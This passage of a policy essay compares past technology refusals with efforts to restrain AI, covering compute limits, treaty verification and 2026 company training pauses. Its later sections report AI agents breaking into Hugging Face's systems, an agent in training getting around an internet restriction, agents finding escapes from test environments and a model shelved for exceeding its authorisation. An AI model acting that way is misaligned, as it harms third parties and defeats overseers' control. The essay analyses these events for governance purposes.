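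A clinic could break the rule by editing embryos where the law is lax, and patients could travel there. Nobody can recognise an edited child by sight, so discovering a breach would depend on staff, parents or a genetic test. The world learned about He Jiankui's experiment because a journalist found his plans and he wanted recognition. A researcher who wanted secrecy might have kept the experiment hidden. He's experiment is the only known breach of the rule, and no further births have come to light since.

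### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to refuse the mirror bacterium, an organism that does not exist. Many molecules of life come in two forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds while examining the risks. The scientists thought that making one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money.

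The danger is uncertain, since nobody has observed such an organism. According to KZ24 News (2026), British government advisers noted that its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. But an experiment to settle the question could itself cause the disaster.

Institutions responded quickly. *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (ECOticias, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization published guidance in February 2026 favouring a clear limit at self-replicating mirror organisms. It also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and that two foundations, Sloan and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders as first steps towards firmer rules.

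The American government went further on 20 July 2026, when its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbade federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The policy cannot stop a company that uses its own money, and the government acknowledges that doing so would take new legislation. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, found that no country had yet passed a law against mirror life and that some scientists thought a ban premature.

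The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning did not think anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, are less confident. They note that some laboratories have said they aim to make a mirror cell, and that others might try because they doubt the danger or imagine they could control it as a weapon. They expect few reliable warning signs, and the first proof of defection might be the organism itself, when it could already be too late to contain it.

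Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States promise never to create mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. This is easier to justify than most one-sided disarmament, because a second mirror organism would give no protection against the first, whereas an army can defend itself against better guns by acquiring them. They also want the United States to work openly with China. The July policy may make this harder, since it bars federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, which include China, according to Huxiu.

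One obstacle to restraining mirror life is that work toward it may become profitable long before anyone can build a mirror cell. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas observed that past refusals were easier when a technology took a long time to develop and offered nothing profitable along the way. Single mirror molecules are already promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists want that research to continue, which means that people who respect the limit will keep developing some of the parts that someone else would need to build a mirror cell.

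### The five cases on the six tests

| Test | US biological weapons | CFCs | Gene splicing, 1974 | Edited embryos | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Passes | Passes | Passes | Partly passes | Fails so far |
| Advantage | Uncertain | Passes | Passes | Small for most couples | Uncertain |
| Deliberation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Non-technical grounds | Mixed | Passes | Mostly passes | Mixed | Mixed |
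| Duration | In force since 1969 | In force since 1989 | Fails, about seven months | In force, with one known breach | Only since 2024 |
| No substitution | Partly passes | Fails | Passes | Mostly fails | Partly passes |

The American renunciation of biological weapons is the strongest of these refusals. The United States destroyed an arsenal it already had, against the advice of its military chiefs, and kept to the decision after discovering that its main rival had cheated. None of the other four has survived a comparable test. The Montreal Protocol has a better record of compliance, but its members gave up much less, because they could continue using refrigerators and spray cans.

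The ban on biological weapons is weakest as evidence that states will give up a military advantage, since nuclear weapons left the United States with little need for germ weapons. But most members of the Biological Weapons Convention have no nuclear weapons, and few appear to have broken it. Many have no enemy worth attacking in this way, and others rely on an ally's protection. Some may also share the old revulsion against poison and disease as weapons, which led governments to ban their use in war in 1925, before most of them knew how well germ weapons would work.

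## How the conditions of past refusals compare with those facing AI

When the United States gave up germ weapons, it still had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Other lasting refusals also had circumstances in their favour, seven of which recur.

- Few capable builders: only a handful of companies could have built a supersonic airliner.
- Visible use: neighbours notice a car in an Amish farmyard, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air.
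- Little profit before completion: an unfinished reactor sells no electricity.
- An acceptable substitute: passengers who could not fly on Concorde could take a slower jet.
- Harm the public can picture: people in Oklahoma City heard the sonic booms for themselves.
- Modest strategic value: no enemy could exploit Austria's lack of a reactor.
- Low dependence: nobody had come to rely on electricity from Zwentendorf.

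The refusals that failed are also consistent with this list of conditions, which could be misleading if it were drawn only from successes. German bans on the ribbon loom did not stop weavers in Basel from using it. Japan's limits on guns ended when foreign warships made modern weapons vital. Taiwan is returning to nuclear power partly because a blockade could cut off the imported gas it uses instead.

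Few refusals had all seven conditions. Germany closed reactors that had recently supplied over a fifth of its electricity, and the United States has kept its pledge to give up germ weapons although no inspector could check it. The conditions make refusal easier, but a determined society can refuse without some of them.

### Few builders, close followers

Few organisations build the most capable AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. In its figures for May 2026, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta all had models within five points of the top score. The index also covers xAI and at least four Chinese developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

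AI differs from supersonic airliners in how quickly others catch up. Epoch found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The true lag may be nearly eight months, because *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two recent open models can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

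If the leading companies stopped, others could catch up within a year or so, and nobody could recall the open models already released. But the followers might slow down too. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic traces 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue to customers who broke its terms. These probably include AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. Without new models from the leading companies to learn from, these companies would have to make more of the advances themselves.

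AI use is also harder to see than a car or a reactor. A letter drafted by a chatbot looks like any other letter. The data centres where companies train their largest models are easy to see, but an outside observer cannot tell what the chips are doing.

### Income along the way

The American supersonic airliner earned nothing while Boeing was developing it, so the project ended when Congress stopped paying. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while they work on the next. Anthropic's revenue grew from 41 million dollars in 2023 to about 33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about 17 billion and OpenAI 10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

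Neither company is profitable yet, and both still need investors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter at 10.9 billion dollars, more than its revenue, and Anthropic's at 567 million. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November valued it at about 2 trillion dollars and, with a private placement, raised more than 107 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

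Investors could change their minds about AI. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Google's owner Alphabet lost nearly 500 billion dollars in market value in one day in October. If investors stopped funding AI, progress might slow abruptly, but that would be a commercial failure like Concorde's, not a refusal.

### Substitutes, fears and rivals

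A company that gave up AI altogether could go back to older software and more staff, though this would be slow and expensive for the tasks that AI does well. But a company that declined only more powerful AI could keep using today's models, which are a good substitute for many purposes.

Most people can picture a reactor accident more easily than an AI system that its makers cannot control. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns in the first of 88 risk factors that its models have behaved in unintended and harmful ways. Voters can, however, see data centres being built nearby, and The Korea Times suggests that scepticism about them helped the Democrats in the American midterm elections. Companies could answer much of that opposition by building in remote places and generating their own power, just as NASA's engineers are trying to make supersonic aircraft quiet. Solving the problems of noise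 and electricity bills would probably end a refusal based on them without making AI any safer.

Strategic value is probably the greatest obstacle to refusing AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes the American vice president, JD Vance, who could not say whether the United States should pause, because China might carry on. This is Ellul's argument from competition. It is persuasive if the winner can control what it builds, but experts dispute whether people could control very powerful AI. If nobody could, winning would offer no protection, just as a second mirror organism would be no defence against the first.

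### How much already depends on AI

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February 2026, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), a Russian report based on Bloomberg's. Fewer than one in ten of them pay, so for many it may still be a convenience. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that over half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least 100,000 dollars in a year. That shows how widely companies use AI, but the sum is trivial for companies that large, so it is weak evidence of how badly they would miss it.

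The money going into data centres is a stronger reason to expect resistance. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) reports that the four companies planned to invest 77 per cent more in 2026 than the year before. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that by the end of October they planned to invest between 720 and 740 billion dollars that year, and had spent over 210 billion in the third quarter.

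Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with payments running to 2045. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) discusses these commitments alongside a September essay in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI capabilities.

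The same chips can train new models or run existing ones, so the two are less contradictory than they look. Epoch estimates that demand for the output of AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If companies trained less, they could probably sell the spare capacity. Ellul's argument from sunk money is therefore a strong objection to switching AI off, but a much weaker one to halting the training of more powerful models.

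### Chips as a point of control

In his August 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas judged that restraint is less likely for AI than for many past technologies. He thought restraint had been helped by long development with no profit along the way, control of the work by one institution, and public dislike of the technology. These features are weaker or absent in AI, which also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. ChatGPT appeared three months after the essay, and AI companies have since earned billions while still developing the technology. His point about profit therefore looks even stronger, though public dislike of AI may have grown.

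The best reply is that the largest models need equipment that few companies can make and that is hard to hide. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Developers install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres that may use as much electricity as a city.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains how inspectors could search for a secret data centre. They could trace sales of specialised components, study satellite images (including infrared ones, which reveal heat), follow local news and visit suspicious sites. They could also check building plans for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

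Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends looking for large training runs, because nobody yet understands the dangers of AI well enough to ban dangerous systems directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban such runs but let services like ChatGPT continue. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field.

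The draft proposes, among other things, limiting the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer questions with the finished model. Slow connections would therefore hamper training much more than everyday use.

Much of the necessary equipment does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that cloud companies can already refuse customers, but that off-switches built into chips are still largely theoretical. New chips take years to design, and replacing the old ones takes longer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips so that rival governments could check the record later, but it offers only a schematic design.

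Developers may also learn to train models on scattered chips. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, over ordinary internet connections between continents. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion, or 100 times as many, so a leading developer can't yet evade a treaty this way.

### Why a limit on computing would have to tighten

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on the computing power used in training would slow AI but not stop it, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, little more than a quarter as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. GPT-4 scored 126 on the index and Kimi K2.5 scored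 148. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have permitted this much better model, though it might have delayed it, since Moonshot could learn from larger models that the limit would have forbidden.

A treaty meant to hold AI at a given level would therefore have to lower its limit repeatedly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that lowering the limit causes little trouble at sites that governments have declared, because inspectors monitor each chip separately. But it eventually makes hidden sites impossible to find, since a smaller training run needs fewer chips and less power.

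If governments did not trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that countries would then give up much more for restraint, because they would lose the use of their existing AI as well. They would no longer have an acceptable substitute for the systems they refused. Reliable monitoring matters because it lets governments refuse powerful systems while keeping the ones people already use.

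The alternative is to restrict research on better algorithms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks a lasting halt may need this, and lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. He accepts that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Research needs much less equipment than training a leading model, and a promising idea can be written down in a notebook, so restrictions on research would be closer to the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated for years, than to the ban on CFCs.

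Finke also recommends that such a treaty last for a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for resuming development. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began one. Such a treaty would be a moratorium, and would count as a postponement under the duration test if development resumed.

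### AI that helps to build AI

Ellul wrote that technique grows "as if" by an inner force. He included the words "as if" because people did all the inventing. AI that improves AI would make the phrase more literal. Mint reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The prospectus also says that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint.

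The volume of code is a poor measure of progress, however, and Anthropic sells the tool that writes it. If research had become many times faster, the models should have improved much faster too. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's best score rose from 126 in March 2023 to 147 in April 2025, or about 10 points a year. It rose about 12 more points over the next year, to 159 in April 2026. The acceleration was modest, and the companies were also spending far more on chips. The scores have wide margins of error, and they stop five months before September, so AI may have sped up research considerably since then. Even so, the scores are hard to reconcile with anything close to a 45-fold gain.

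Writing code is also only part of the work. Scher names computing power, algorithms and data as the main sources of progress. Claude can help with algorithms, but more computing power requires factories, power stations and construction workers.

Even a moderate acceleration in AI research would weaken a treaty that limits computing power. Suppose the computing power needed for a dangerous model halves every year, and a treaty permits an eighth of what such a model needs today. The limit would work for three years. If AI-assisted research cut the halving time to six months, the limit would work for only 18 months.

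Fully automated research would fit Ellul's idea that technique augments itself much better than his account of how it does so. He described thousands of technicians making small improvements, with nobody choosing the overall result. A company that set AI to improve itself would need an enormous data centre, and identifiable people would have to approve the money and electricity. At Anthropic, the seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast those votes on ordinary matters. The growth would need fewer people, but they would have more power to stop it, although competition might make them unwilling to use that power.

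### All AI, one class of AI, or a slower pace

How far these conditions count against restraint depends on what a society wants to refuse.

| Condition | Refusing all AI | Refusing superintelligence | Slowing the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable builders | No, since anyone can run an open model | Yes, for now | Yes, but followers are close |
| Visible use | No | Partly, through large training runs | Partly, through large training runs |
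| Little profit before completion | No | No, since the steps towards it sell | No |
| Acceptable substitute | Poor | Good, in existing AI | Good, in existing AI |
| Harm the public can picture | Partly | Weakly | Partly |
| Modest strategic value | No | Disputed | Only if rivals slow down too |
| Low dependence | No, and dependence is growing | Yes, since nobody uses it yet | Partly, since investors expect growth |

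Refusing all AI is realistic for a small community such as an Amish church, but hardly for a country, whose companies and army would have to compete with others that use it. The country would also have to take away something that a large share of its population already uses every week.

Refusing superintelligence has much better prospects. Nobody would lose a tool they rely on, and only a few organisations could attempt to build it soon. The main difficulty is that superintelligence has no clear boundary with the AI that companies sell today, whereas the sound barrier separates supersonic aircraft from ordinary jets. Each step towards it is likely to be profitable, which makes it harder to say when to stop. Superintelligence would fail the availability test for now, like the mirror bacterium, so a ban would be only weak evidence against automatism until someone could build it.

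A slowdown differs from a refusal because the technology still arrives. It could make a later refusal more likely if people used the time to find out what AI would do to them, which Winner thought people usually learn about a technology too late. The United States could also slow down alone for a while, since Finke puts its models about seven months ahead of China's. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, China would close the gap in 14 months, or later if its developers depend on learning from American models. To slow down for longer without losing its lead, the United States would need China to slow down too.

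## Attempts to restrain AI so far

No leading AI developer has given up building more capable models. But in 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. People outside the companies had been asking for a pause since 2023.

### Two appeals and a withdrawn pledge

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, that month. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. A pause might have made little difference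 to OpenAI, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares using them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about technical research, but governments could have used a six-month pause to prepare laws and train inspectors, which did not require better models.

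In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, though the heads of the leading AI companies did not, and no major government has enacted such a ban. The demand is more radical than the 2023 letter because the ban would continue if scientists declared superintelligence safe but the public still did not want it.

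Anthropic had made a narrower promise in 2023, to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, a condition that in effect made Ellul's argument from competition company policy.

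In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei used the same phrase in the title of his September essay. By then OpenAI had stopped some of its training.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed a July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, including the training that prepares its latest models for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days after that run began, OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model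 at the time.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use that let them operate tools such as a web browser. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the decision to earlier incidents over the summer.

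This pause has also ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. Rivals who wanted to match the pause therefore could not have learned from OpenAI's public statements that it had ended until about three weeks later.

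OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed test environments. The agents found several, including some that led to the open internet, which the company fixed before resuming training. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

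### A shelved model and its successor

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. It shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

At about the same time, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation. Prices in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) imply that Sol cost a fifth as much to use as GPT-6 Astra. So OpenAI had held back its most powerful new product but kept selling the rest of its range.

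On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new model for the hardest projects. The shelving therefore delayed a new Astra by only 17 to 47 days, depending on when in October the shelved model would have appeared. The replacement is also more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, scoring 62 on a widely used index compared with about 57. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the first public model that OpenAI rates as "high" for its ability to speed up AI development.

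Mynavi News reports that before GPT-6.2 appeared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed Astra on the index at a lower price. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That is plausible, though an 11-day pause can explain only a small part of its rivals' gains.

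### Anthropic's delay

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that over the summer it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Amodei's September essay added a commitment to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI promised to match it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company has fully kept this promise, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. METR did get enough access to Anthropic to publish an estimate in November. The company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier by that estimate, largely with the help of AI, so there was little sign of the slower pace Amodei had called for two months before.

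Amodei took a more concrete step on 30 November, when he announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company wants to protect the model better against theft and make its behaviour match people's intentions more closely. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. It was still in force in early December, and he has said Anthropic will extend it if the safety work is not good enough by January.

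The delay covers only part of the company's work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security, and more than 100 others are to follow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models, but gives no end date.

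Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei recommends that a law require 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he calls the company's measures experiments, so the company has not committed to continuing them.

The decision is still hard to reconcile with the argument from competition. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet Anthropic accepted a six-week delay without waiting for the others to do the same. Its shares also rose by 15.9 per cent that day, though a single day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

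### How much time the measures buy

Anthropic's delay of a training run from November to January may put off dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. The January run should therefore be better than the November run would have been. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which gives a median postponement of two or three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

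He expects more from the waiting period. In the model, if the company kept to a 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on contested assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself.

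Other critics think such delays hardly count as slowing down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September essay to a proposal to drive through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once rapid self-improvement begins. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because Anthropic could keep using its older models for research.

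### Conditional promises

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable.

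OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower figure is better. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figure is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

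Amodei wants the law to settle these questions because he does not think the public should rely on companies to regulate themselves. Neither company proposes to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. His answer would help to show how far competition is the obstacle to a pause. If he would refuse even then, pressure from rivals is only part of his reason for developing AI, and he also wants it developed.

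Distrust between the companies makes a joint pause harder. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that each laboratory's leader may believe only he can handle the power advanced AI would bring. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports that Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly alongside others. The companies have since slowed down separately, at different times and for different reasons.

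### What governments have decided

The companies cannot easily set a common pace on their own. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. President Trump, however, has shown no wish to slow AI down. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that he promised on 29 September never to stifle the technology.

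The same day, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this does not limit the pace of development either. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

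Some cities and small states have been more willing to refuse, but they have refused data centres rather than AI itself. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a large project near the wells that supply the city. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and began to allow them again in 2022 under stricter conditions. Meanwhile developers built many across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. Such limits can protect a town's water or a country's power supply, but they do little to restrain AI unless so many places adopt them that companies run out of sites.

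### Repairing a product or refusing it

A pause to fix a fault is often part of making a product work. After two crashes, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 Max for 20 months from March 2019 while Boeing changed the flight-control software. The grounding lasted far longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, but hardly anyone would call it a refusal of the aircraft, because everyone involved wanted it to fly again once it was safe.

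The two differ in whether people would still hold back after the repair. OpenAI resumed training once it had closed the gaps it had found. It wanted agents that stay where they are put, as any paying customer would. Ellul could fairly describe this as technicians perfecting a method.

That description is incomplete, however, because the harm fell largely on other people. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the attack. OpenAI stopped all the runs, while a company that cared only about output might have repaired the faulty one and continued the others. OpenAI also had reason to fear lawsuits and new regulation, so its motives were probably mixed.

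| Test | OpenAI's training pauses | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Advantage | Passes | Uncertain, given the fault | Passes | Passes |
| Deliberation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Non-technical grounds | Mixed | Mostly fails | Mixed | Mostly passes |
| Duration | Fails, both over within weeks | Fails, successor released in November | In force until at least January | Fails by design |
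| No substitution | Partly passes | Fails | Partly passes | Mostly fails |

Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to classify than OpenAI's pauses because nothing had gone wrong. But it too will end when the company is satisfied with its own work, and that work has commercial value. Better security stops rivals from stealing the model, and customers prefer a model that does what they intend.

Of these measures, the 14-day wait is the closest in kind to a refusal, although it is very short. The new model works, and Anthropic could use it immediately for some of its most valuable research. The wait is meant to keep progress from becoming too fast, and no repair has to be finished before it ends. If a law extended such a wait to many years, society would be refusing an available and very powerful research method because it did not want the results so soon.

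The OpenAI pauses count slightly against Ellul's picture of growth that nobody decides, because a few identifiable people stopped some of the world's most advanced research within days. They are much weaker evidence about automatism, since the same people resumed the research as soon as they thought it would work properly. Anthropic's delay would be a better test if its safety work were still unfinished in the spring and its rivals had released stronger models. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the safety work is unfinished, but he has not said what he would do if rivals had also released stronger models.
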